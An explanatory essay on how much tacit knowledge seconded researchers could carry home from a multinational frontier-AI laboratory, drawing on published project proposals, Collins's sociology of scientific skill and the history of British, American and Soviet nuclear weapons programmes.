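# Tacit knowledge that seconded researchers take home from a joint AI project

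## Joint AI projects, seconded staff and tacit knowledge

A joint AI project is a laboratory that several governments run together to build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems as capable, or nearly as capable, as any in existence. Policy researchers have published several designs for one, but no such laboratory is operating yet. The closest is the European Future AI Lab. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set it up with private companies and over €1 billion in initial funding, and expect it to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

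The governments behind such a laboratory would probably lend it some of their own researchers. A secondee is a researcher whose home employer lends them to the project and keeps a post for them to return to. When the loan ends, the secondee rejoins a home programme, meaning a member state's own AI effort, public or private, outside the joint project.

How much would secondees learn in the joint laboratory, and how much of it could they use at home? Would competing governments, expecting this transfer, hold back their own staff or refuse the other side's? A rival has little to fear if returning staff take home very little, but if they take home a great deal, the transfer that makes membership attractive to a country that is behind is a disadvantage for a country that is ahead.

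### Knowledge, spillover and relative gains

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down, store and copy, such as a bread recipe, so another person can learn it without meeting them. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could, so it passes mainly from person to person. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough needs no more kneading. An apprentice usually learns this by kneading beside her, although the baker could put some of it into words if asked.

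An AI laboratory has plenty of both explicit and tacit knowledge. Its code and its model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) are files, and a government can encrypt them, log every copy or share them under a treaty. The government has no comparable control over a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth the computing time. A joint project's rules for its files therefore cover only part of what its staff take with them when they leave.

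A spillover is capability that a home programme gains from the joint project without having developed it itself. In a small example from particle physics, *SMARTHEP* (2026) describes a doctoral training network in real-time data analysis at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The network sent its students to work with a supervisor at another member institution for several months. Students who went to the company Ximantis AB became familiar with graph neural networks, a kind of machine learning for data made up of linked points. If one of them then introduced the method to her own physics group, that would be a spillover, because someone else had paid to develop the skill.

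Relative gains are what a state gains from an arrangement compared with what its rival gains. Suppose two shops on one street share a delivery van. Both save money, but one saves three times as much and can now cut its prices, so the other's owner may go back to paying for a van alone. A government that reasons this way can turn down a joint project that would have left it better off. Spillovers can create such a difference because members may start with very different amounts to learn from each other.

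### Three ways to staff a joint project

Whether researchers go home depends first on who employs them. Secondees still have an employer at home, and the terms of the loan provide for their return. Visiting researchers also keep their jobs at home and come for a few weeks or months. Permanent international staff are employed only by the joint project. When they leave, they may join a programme at home, but they may just as easily join a company in a third country or stay where they are.

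Even secondees may not return home, because their hosts may hire them. *SMARTHEP* lists a possible hiring pipeline for the industrial partners among the benefits of its secondments. Hosting can also take a lot of time for the immediate commercial gain, as it did for Ximantis, which took two students, though the work led to joint articles.

The length of a secondment matters because tacit knowledge passes through contact. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a white paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence issued in 2022, proposed a multilateral institute at an American university, with permanent staff in an on-site laboratory and a programme of short residencies, fellowships and workshops. The short visits were meant partly for researchers who could not leave their employers, or be "on loan", for long periods.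 But Zhang and colleagues also held that meeting in person, including by chance, is essential to the transfer of knowledge, and the visits that a home employer can most easily allow leave the least time for working side by side. A government that wants its people to come back with new skills would do better to press for long secondments, while one that wants to keep those skills inside the project would prefer permanent staff, and both governments could be members of the same project.

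### What the proposals provide

People who design joint AI projects have mostly thought about who would pay, who would vote and who would hold the model weights. When they plan for staff, they mainly consider how to attract them.

The research group Forethought built its plan for an international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) around the United States. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an organisation that would develop AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The plan is tentative. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces this note and its companions, describes most of them as closer to work in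 progress, from a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to continue.

The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Since votes follow equity and most decisions need only a simple majority, the United States could make those decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Other countries could join by buying equity and accepting the rules, and Forethought wants to encourage China to do so, which could bring rival states into the same project.

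The organisation would contract the work of building the AI out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the researchers would presumably be company employees, but the main text of the note has no provision on who employs them, on secondment or on what happens when foreign researchers go home. Forethought does discuss foreign researchers coming to work on AI projects. It lists access to other countries' talent among the reasons for the United States to join, and a ban on their citizens working on American AI projects among the threats those countries could make.

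Members would continue their home programmes but agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the count of arithmetic steps in a training run) unless the project approved it and could verify that the model would not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. A returning researcher's experience of running the largest training jobs would therefore have few lawful uses at home. Knowing how to get a better model out of the same amount of computing would become more valuable, because that is how a home programme could advance within the limit. The draft treaty lets the organisation adjust the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, but it could respond to such gains only if it noticed them.

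Forethought's proposed security measures focus on the model weights. Each founding member would hold an encrypted part of the weights, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to stop outsiders from stealing the models and the United States from seizing them. They do not protect the knowledge researchers carry in their heads, although Forethought acknowledges that a project with more participants could be harder to secure than a purely American one.

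In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership without the United States. Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November, is addressed to "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing capacity but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They name no founding members. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states, to bring enough researchers together in one place.

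Abecassis and colleagues do not settle who would employ those researchers, but they expect to "call home" leading people, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people from bridge powers who have made their careers in American companies. Recruits from those companies would have no post in a member state to return to, so they would resemble permanent staff more than secondees, and the first large transfer of tacit knowledge would be into the project. The closest the paper comes to discussing secondment is a note on contributions, which suggests that members could supply money, computing capacity, data or talent, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion.

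They also want the members to share what they jointly develop, including industrial secrets, because frontier laboratories protect their methods by secrecy far more than by patents. Under such an agreement, a secondee would mostly bring home information that the home government already had a right to see, plus whatever the documents leave out. But if access is proportional, a member that had paid little and held a narrow licence could still get back a researcher who had worked on everything, and the memo has no rule for that case. The loss to the other members might be modest, since Abecassis and colleagues expect national companies to work downstream, adapting the shared models and building applications on them. They also count "CERN-like spillovers" among the benefits that would remain if the partnership never reached the frontier.

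The most direct statement about returning staff is in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory. The project's founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues want partner countries involved during development because scientists and engineers then "bring techniques back to their home institutions", and they expect this to speed up adoption. They also warn against the transfer of sensitive technology to geopolitical competitors. Under the plan, members could lose votes or access for misconduct and could be expelled for unauthorised technology transfer.

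Petropoulos and colleagues would separate welcome transfer from the unauthorised kind mostly through how programmes are organised. Less sensitive programmes would run through universities and companies in the member countries, whose researchers could stay with their own employers. Sensitive work, for example on AI for cybersecurity, would go to in-house teams with very limited outside collaboration. The researchers who could most easily return home would therefore have seen the least sensitive material. Companies could also contribute staff to a programme in exchange for part of the intellectual property. But programmes last five to seven years, and the plan sets no terms for in-house researchers who then want to work for a national laboratory.

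The favourable view of researchers returning home rests largely on the original CERN. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success partly to scientists coming from all over Europe for shorter or longer periods and then going back to their institutions, research groups and companies. They call this very effective knowledge transfer but do not measure it. Hoos is also one of the people behind the Oxford memo, which does not mention returning staff. The comparison with CERN is weakest on rivalry, because a government has much less to lose when a neighbour gets better at particle physics than when it gets better at a technology with military and commercial uses.

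The design of a joint project can affect how valuable its returning staff are. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private laboratory that would train open-source base models and give them away. Public AI (2025), an organisation incubating the idea, calls it a laboratory "for the rest of the world". If the finished models are free to all, no member gains an advantage by holding them, and the main thing staff could take home that outsiders could not download would be the experience of making them. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private partnership of the United States and its allies, which could either complement national computing projects or replace them. If it replaced them, a secondee might have no sizeable home programme to return to.

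The amount that staff can bring home is also limited by what the project has learned, which depends partly on its funding. Abecassis and colleagues forecast that the leading training run of 2027 will cost about $2.8 billion and the leading computing cluster about $10.8 billion. Petropoulos and colleagues ask for €30 to 35 billion over three years. The European Future AI Lab's initial funding is small by comparison, although its members could also lend it public computing capacity, to which the EU has committed more than €20 billion according to the Oxford memo. Unless they lend it that capacity, researchers returning from the lab might have less to teach their home programmes than colleagues who had spent the same years at a leading American company.

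## How tacit knowledge passes between people and groups

A researcher back from a joint project still has to pass on what she knows to colleagues who stayed behind. Sociologists of science have studied this step since the 1970s, mostly by tracing how one laboratory learned to do something another could already do.

### Learning to build a laser

Early in 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory built a new kind of gas laser, which stayed secret until 1970. The laboratory then announced it as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser, and other laboratories set out to make their own. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

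In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how the technique for building TEA lasers spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he interviewed their members in depth. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Because a laser either works or doesn't, he could tell whether a laboratory had learned to build one.

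Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried and the literature was already considerable. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a move of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links between laboratories, and four of them involved someone moving for a long period, for example as a student or visiting fellow. Twice, people told Collins that they had failed to learn from a contact who had all the particulars but had never built the laser himself. If the same holds for a joint AI project, a government would gain more from a researcher who had done the work than from an official who had read every report.

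Some authors had left details out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for a reader to do it too. In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, close to the top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Builders could also believe a detail mattered when it did not. One British laboratory thought it had to machine its electrodes very precisely, and could not do it. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of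 aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that cooperation might have saved about six months and £2,000.

Because the British universities were competing, they did not cooperate. They rarely refused a visit, but they might show only part of the apparatus, or answer questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. A government defence laboratory was much more open. Collins's explanation is that it was ahead of the others, so it had the most to teach and risked the least by teaching it. Personal connections also helped. Most of the twelve links grew out of earlier dealings or acquaintance, and one began because a scientist had been best man at a colleague's wedding. A joint project would create many such connections, so a secondee who had gone home could still ring a former colleague with a question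 that the documents don't answer.

Collins warned that his case suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so the scientists had picked up little of the necessary skill in their training, and much of that skill was visible in the equipment. He did not claim that contact was the only route. The British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Contact therefore saves time, but perhaps not much when outsiders are already close to the answer.

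In a later case, a group learned to make a difficult measurement with three weeks of contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that a group at Moscow State University had measured how long a sapphire crystal goes on ringing after it starts to vibrate, which mattered to designers of gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years no Western laboratory came close to the Russian result. In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not achieve the measurement on either visit, but the Glasgow group became convinced that the Russians were right. It kept trying through months of failure, including three weeks on a crystal that was not as good as the Russian visitor had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they succeeded. A member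 of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

This case suggests that short secondments can also transfer a lot of tacit knowledge. However, the Glasgow physicists had already been working on the same measurement, and both sides wanted them to succeed.

### Untold knowledge, bodily skill and community knowledge

The laser builders lacked several kinds of knowledge, which Collins did not separate until much later. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes between relational tacit knowledge, which is untold, somatic tacit knowledge, which is bodily skill, and collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community.

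Untold knowledge is whatever people could describe if someone made the effort. According to Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, it stays untold for no deep reason. People may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise that the other person needs to know. Where to put the capacitor is an example. People can pass on untold knowledge in a sentence, even over the telephone, but somebody has to notice what has been left unsaid, and the easiest way to do that is to watch the other person work. A secondee who has seen the work done could make much of this knowledge explicit by writing it down soon after returning, and the home programme could then copy it without her help.

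Bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, are things people can do without being able to say how. People learn them by practising, preferably beside someone who can correct them. A secondee takes these skills home, but she then has to train her colleagues one or a few at a time. Collins thinks science could in principle describe these skills too, which is one reason machines can sometimes take them over.

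Community knowledge, such as the rules of a language, is what people learn by living among others who share it. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people around the baker accept. A laboratory probably has similar shared standards, for instance about when a result is solid enough to build on. A secondee can absorb them over months of working there. At home she is among people with other standards, and those of the laboratory she left keep changing. Collins sees no foreseeable way to put this kind of knowledge fully into words.

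Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, denies that Collins has shown collective tacit knowledge to exist. In Turner's view, Collins treats evidence about people interacting as evidence of facts about a collective. If Turner is right, individual members hold everything a laboratory knows, and could take all of it with them if enough of them left together. The dispute changes little for a single secondee, because the colleagues she learned to work with stay behind either way.

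People normally need all three kinds of tacit knowledge at once, and the three feel the same to a learner, which Collins thinks is why nobody had separated them before. He now says that much of what the laser builders had to learn from each other was untold knowledge. This weakens one common reading of his first study. The scientists could not learn from the articles, but much of what they were missing could have been written down in them if the builders had been willing to include it and had known that it mattered. A home programme that questioned its returning staff carefully might therefore recover more than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests.

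### What the bomb designers knew

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied these ideas to nuclear weapons in 1995. They argued that people can store explicit knowledge indefinitely, but skills decay without practice and die out if nobody teaches them to a new generation. If designing a weapon depends on such skills, a state that stopped for perhaps two generations would have to reinvent the weapon, even if it had kept every document. They looked for evidence in the history of Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory, interviews with weapons designers, and the spread of the weapon to other countries.

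The founders of Los Alamos expected a small laboratory. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. The physicist Edward Teller recalled a friend advising him not to go, because the rest would be easy once someone had produced the nuclear material. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, in fields where the physicists had little experience.

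That is about seventy times the first plan, but the increase does not measure tacit knowledge. Part of it came from a decision to do more chemical work on site. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other disciplines, such as metallurgy, though they doubt that this explains everything. The figures do show that very good physicists who already had the theory badly underestimated how much else they would need.

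MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, both designers and computing specialists. By then designers worked with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they said they still depended on judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which changes would matter. One had tried to put this into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and never more than eighty. The younger ones learned by working with senior colleagues, who also reviewed their results.

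If frontier AI also took five years to learn, a researcher on a two-year loan would leave before she was much use to anyone. But the five-year figure is for a designer starting from general physics, and governments would probably send experienced people.

The designers had an interest in giving these answers. Many opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case if no computer could replace the experience gained from testing. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were sufficient either. The evidence is also limited because most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and judgement may matter less with simpler designs.

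Other countries' programmes generally took longer than the original, even when they had documents from an earlier programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to give the difference in months, because those countries also had to produce the nuclear material and did not all work with equal urgency. Latecomers had the advantage of knowing that it could be done, so they could concentrate their money and staff on approaches that had worked.

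The interviews also covered how judgement can suffer without practice. During a voluntary three-year halt in testing that began in 1958, designers came to trust their computer programs more, particularly as some senior people left. They lost that confidence when tests resumed and one revealed an effect they had seriously underestimated. A returning AI researcher's judgement could suffer in a similar way under a limit on large training runs like the one Forethought proposes, because she would have few chances at home to check it against a new run of the largest size.

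### Cases that test the argument

The United States set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in September 1952. Once cleared, its staff could use the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but few of them had designed a weapon. The core was a group of about forty from Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists with recent doctorates. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that had held the device standing. A third test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

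Michael Aaron Dennis, in the 2013 CIA journal article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, uses Livermore to show how little documents can do even for competent people in the same country. But Livermore had chosen to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos. Its failures suggest that the documents did not give its designers the judgement to depart safely from a proven design. They do not show whether the designers could have copied one, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded.

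Relations between the two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, were also bad. Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Teller, who had founded Livermore, and felt that others had taken credit for their work. Los Alamos gave Livermore proper formal access and some technical help, but their staff often found it difficult to work together in person. Staff from rival governments might find it harder still, since these two laboratories served the same government.

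According to an Iranian official, whose account writers on proliferation have often repeated, technicians assembled some early centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) with their bare hands, and the residue from their fingers was enough to ruin the machines. An experienced colleague could have prevented this by telling them to wear gloves. The story rests on the official's word and does not establish how much time Iran lost. If it is true, the technicians lacked a simple piece of knowledge that nobody had told them, which one visitor could have supplied on the first day, as could a manual.

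The Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus recounts in *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), looks like strong evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to produce a credible one from unclassified sources. They worked part-time, beginning in the university library. To test an idea, they described the test in writing. An intermediary took the description to weapons designers they never met, who calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists submitted their design in 1967, and a designer at Livermore eventually told them that it would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

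Nautilus concludes that scientific know-how was not what limited a country trying to build a bomb. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because nobody built the device, and other programmes had met most of their practical difficulties at the building stage. The three also had experienced designers answering their questions for three years, which few real beginners would have. Still, they got a long way without working beside an expert, which is reason to be cautious about treating design, as opposed to construction, as a skill that only an apprentice can learn.

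Techniques also become easier with time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which copies stretches of DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Dennis notes that laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff to use it. Cyclotrons, early machines for accelerating particles, also became easier to use. In the 1930s Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work, because the publications from Ernest Lawrence's Berkeley group were not enough. Today companies can buy an accelerator for industrial use. Collins describes several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. People tell each other what they had left unsaid, scientists come to understand why a habit matters and can then write it down, the skill spreads from person to person,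 or a manufacturer packages the procedure as equipment.

What a secondee brings home therefore becomes less valuable as a technique matures. She might save her colleagues years of work if she returned while only a few people could use the technique, but only a few weeks once a company had begun to sell it. Buying equipment does not remove the need for skilled people, however. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that Iraq was still short of them in 1991, although it had bought much of what it needed abroad. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures, but is unlikely to stop it.

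### One returning person or a returning team

Benjamin Sims has pointed out that the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons is spread over many specialities and includes knowing how to coordinate them, although interviews with designers can give the impression that a few dozen people hold the essential part. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's own material, workers in the production plants learned to bridge gaps in the written specifications. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore were handling 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. To reproduce this arrangement, another country would need good machinists, good designers and some experience of how the two groups settle questions between them.

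One person has sometimes been enough to pass on tacit knowledge. Tuve hired a single Berkeley graduate for his cyclotron, and a single physicist took the sapphire measurement from Glasgow to Stanford. At Los Alamos, the American physicists' work on one difficult problem was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced member of the British delegation, contributed the simple physical reasoning it lacked. But Taylor was talking to some of the best physicists in the world, who could build on his reasoning. The cyclotron and the sapphire measurement were also small enough for one person to know most of what they required.

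Nobody could have learned the whole of Los Alamos in that way. A lone secondee returning from a large laboratory would bring back her own speciality and some idea of what the neighbouring groups did and whom to ask. A team could bring back several specialities that fit together and, if its members had worked with one another, some of the coordination. Sending many people does not guarantee this, because ten secondees from one country scattered over ten groups would come home as ten specialists who had never worked as a team. The British had more than twenty people at Los Alamos, spread widely over its divisions, and still went home with gaps in their knowledge. A government that wanted to bring back a working method as well as individual skills would try to have some of its people placed together and then keep them together at home.

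### What the home programme must already know

Collins noticed in 1974 that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal based a theory on a similar observation about companies. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A company's research therefore produces results and also enables the company to understand what others have found. The theory concerns firms, but it also applies fairly well to a laboratory that takes back a secondee.

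Cohen and Levinthal thought that an organisation's absorptive capacity depends both on its members' abilities and on how well knowledge moves inside it, especially from the people who deal with outsiders to those who will use what they bring. A returning secondee brings knowledge in from outside. If her colleagues know too little of her subject, they may not understand why her suggestions matter, and if she returns to a post far from the relevant work, the people doing that work may never hear them.

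Suppose a method draws on ten specialities and a secondee comes home with one of them. Her home programme can now use the whole method if it already has the other nine, but not if it has only three. Real specialities are less sharply divided than this, but the same secondment can still be worth much more to one member than to another for this reason. The largest gain probably goes to a programme a little way behind the joint project, because a programme far behind cannot yet use most of what its secondee has learned, and one that is already level has little left to learn. A leading member worried about relative gains would therefore have more reason to watch its nearest rival than the weakest country in the partnership.

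Cohen and Levinthal also argued that absorptive capacity accumulates. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise an opportunity there, and may find it too expensive to catch up. A government could put itself in the same position by closing its national AI programme to pay for its share of a joint one. Its secondees might learn as much as anyone else's, but few colleagues at home would be able to use what they learned.

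## What scientists brought home from joint nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes have left the longest record of scientists learning in one country's laboratory and then working for another country. Only some of these scientists resembled secondees. The British government sent scientists to Los Alamos and expected most of them back, but A. Q. Khan was a private employee in the Netherlands, and Gernot Zippe was a captive in the Soviet Union. Writers who have studied the record disagree about how much knowledge such people brought with them.

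### Two readings of the record

After the Cold War, the United States paid for projects to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in work because it feared they would sell their skills to governments trying to build a bomb. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) points out that this exodus never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had programmes that presumably needed experts. She found that successful programmes rely almost entirely on their own citizens. In many cases, a significant number of the first generation trained abroad, often under the cover of a civil energy programme, then came home to build up the national programme and teach others.

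South Africa is her main example. In the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but did not know how to run a nuclear programme. It sent some of them to European and American laboratories, partly through Atoms for Peace, an American scheme for sharing civil nuclear technology. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Another head of the board, Waldo Stumpf, had worked on a German reactor programme at Karlsruhe. Most of this training was in civil technology. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, South Africa began work on nuclear weapons in 1971 and had one in 1979.

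Carrigan looked mainly at countries that succeeded or came close. She does not count the many others that sent scientists abroad under Atoms for Peace and never built a weapon. Her evidence therefore shows that foreign training is common among successful programmes, but not that it makes success likely or how much time it saves. The American wartime project, the first such programme, depended heavily on refugees from Europe, which weakens her claim that successful states almost never recruit foreigners. Dennis cites later reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, which would be another exception if true.

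Dennis reads the British and Soviet cases very differently. Both countries tried to copy an American bomb. Britain had people who had helped to make it and the Soviet Union had documents about it, yet both ended up reconstructing much of the original project. He writes that tacit knowledge was "invented anew" more than it was transferred. He concedes that India and Israel seem to have carried some knowledge from their civil programmes into their weapons programmes.

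If Carrigan is right, a government should treat the return of trained staff as one of the main ways a rival catches up, but on Dennis's view those staff would still have most of the work to do when they got home.

### The British at Los Alamos

The British Mission to Los Alamos is the closest historical match to a secondment. Britain had begun serious work on a bomb before the United States, but by 1943 it could not keep up. After Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in August of that year to resume cooperation, the British learned that the Americans expected to spend more than a billion dollars. Britain spent only about half a million pounds in 1943 (Fakley 1983, *The British Mission*). James Chadwick, the senior British scientist in the United States, concluded that his colleagues should help the Americans and give up on a wartime project at home.

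Fakley lists 19 members of the mission. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, also gives 19, but she includes the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and his son, who are not on Fakley's list. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number above 20, and Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, puts it at no more than about 30. The counts probably differ because some include consultants and short-term visitors. By any count, the mission was a tiny part of the laboratory.

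The first two members of the British mission arrived before the end of 1943 and the last, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947, so nobody stayed longer than about three and a half years. William Penney, who would lead the British weapons programme, arrived in June 1944 and went home in November 1945. The Americans placed the mission's members in existing groups instead of keeping them together. Most worked on the plutonium bomb, the more difficult of the two designs, and on assembling the weapon. Six of the 19 headed joint groups and another headed a section. Penney sat on the small committee that advised on the direction of the whole laboratory. No British scientist joined the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

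How much the Americans needed the British scientists is disputed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, called the British contribution substantial but said that the United States could have managed without it. Lee agrees that the Americans would have had a bomb before Germany even without the British, though she thinks the mission had far more influence than its size suggests. Fakley regards the benefit to Britain as beyond dispute, but he was a senior adviser in the British defence ministry and Penney edited his text, so he had reasons to think well of the mission. Whatever the British contributed, they saw much of the inside of a project that their own government could not have afforded.

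### What Penney's team had and what it lacked

Penney had meant to return to university life, but in January 1946 he took charge of the Ministry of Supply's armaments research. He then spent most of that year helping the Americans with their tests at Bikini Atoll. In November he gave his superiors a plan for a British weapons section, which he had typed himself to keep it secret. On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers decided to build a bomb. By then an American law of 1946 had ended technical cooperation.

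The British had left their written records at Los Alamos, and Piccolo notes that they lost access even to their own reports. Former members of the mission therefore wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating the work. The most useful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union. His spying had given him an outstanding memory of the laboratory's work, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers away with him, so Britain started with more than it would have had from honest secondees alone.

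Few of the 19 joined the weapons team. *First Waltz*, a history of the first British bomb to enter service, names only Penney as a Los Alamos veteran on the team. Fuchs, Titterton and Egon Bretscher were working on atomic energy research at Harwell, near Oxford, and the others had moved to other jobs. George Placzek stayed in the United States and James Tuck went back to Los Alamos in 1950, so Lee overstates the case in saying that every member of the mission returned to a senior career in Britain. Police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, more than two years before the British test. *First Waltz* credits Penney with both the formal knowledge and the tacit know-how to pass on the essentials of making a bomb, and if that is right, a great deal depended on him.

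The returning scientists also influenced what Britain chose to build. Those who had stayed at home strongly favoured uranium for the bomb, while those who had worked in the United States argued for plutonium, although they had neither designed the reactors that make it nor learned how to extract it. The government chose plutonium, mainly because it was cheaper. Manuals do not contain this kind of advice. A secondee to a joint AI project might similarly come home convinced that one line of research was worth more than another, and her government might save a lot of money by listening to her.

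The former mission members came home without many of the practical skills they needed. They could list the parts of the bomb, explain its principles clearly and describe a finished part, but they did not necessarily know how to make one. Their knowledge was thinnest on plutonium metal, as one would expect, since none of them had worked in the plutonium groups. Even where they felt confident, they met unforeseen problems in manufacture. They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still in American files. At Los Alamos they had been scientists in a large organisation, and its engineers and production workers had held much of the knowledge they now needed.

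They also underestimated the work, despite having seen the original project. In November 1944 British scientists planned a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, to cover reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, of whom over 1,000 worked on weapons. Penney first thought he would need about 220 people, but within two years, by the middle of 1948, he needed nearly 500. His estimate was still much closer than Oppenheimer's had been in 1942.

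A second group of British scientists came home from Canada with more complete knowledge. During the war Britain and Canada had run the Montreal Laboratory, which designed reactors and worked on extracting plutonium. Its British staff designed a research reactor that started up at Harwell in July 1948. They also devised the extraction process later used on an industrial scale at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The process still needed much development work, but the plant opened on time and exceeded its targets for twelve years. These scientists had done the whole design themselves, whereas the mission's members had each worked on a part of someone else's project. The Windscale reactors were less successful. Their designers made faulty calculations, and they had to change a layout already in production after an American reactor expert, Walter Zinn, visited in 1948 and told them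 something they had not known, which may have spared them a serious mistake.

Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build it. The Royal Air Force received its first weapons in November 1953 but did not drop a live one from an aircraft until October 1956. According to *First Waltz*, the early weapons were hand-made prototypes, sound in principle but with unpolished engineering. Britain's own version was, however, safer to load and kept better in storage than the American weapons of 1946.

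The host country also lost knowledge. When David Lilienthal became chairman of the new American Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, he found one usable bomb and few people who could assemble another, because the wartime staff had gone home. If a joint laboratory lets its own staff go, its lead over the researchers who return home can therefore shrink.

### The Soviet Union, with documents but no returning staff

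The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs, but no Soviet scientist had taken part in the American project and nobody from that project joined the Soviet one. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the description in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own bomb but thought it safer to copy one that had worked. The Soviet Union tested the copy on 29 August 1949. The British had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1954.

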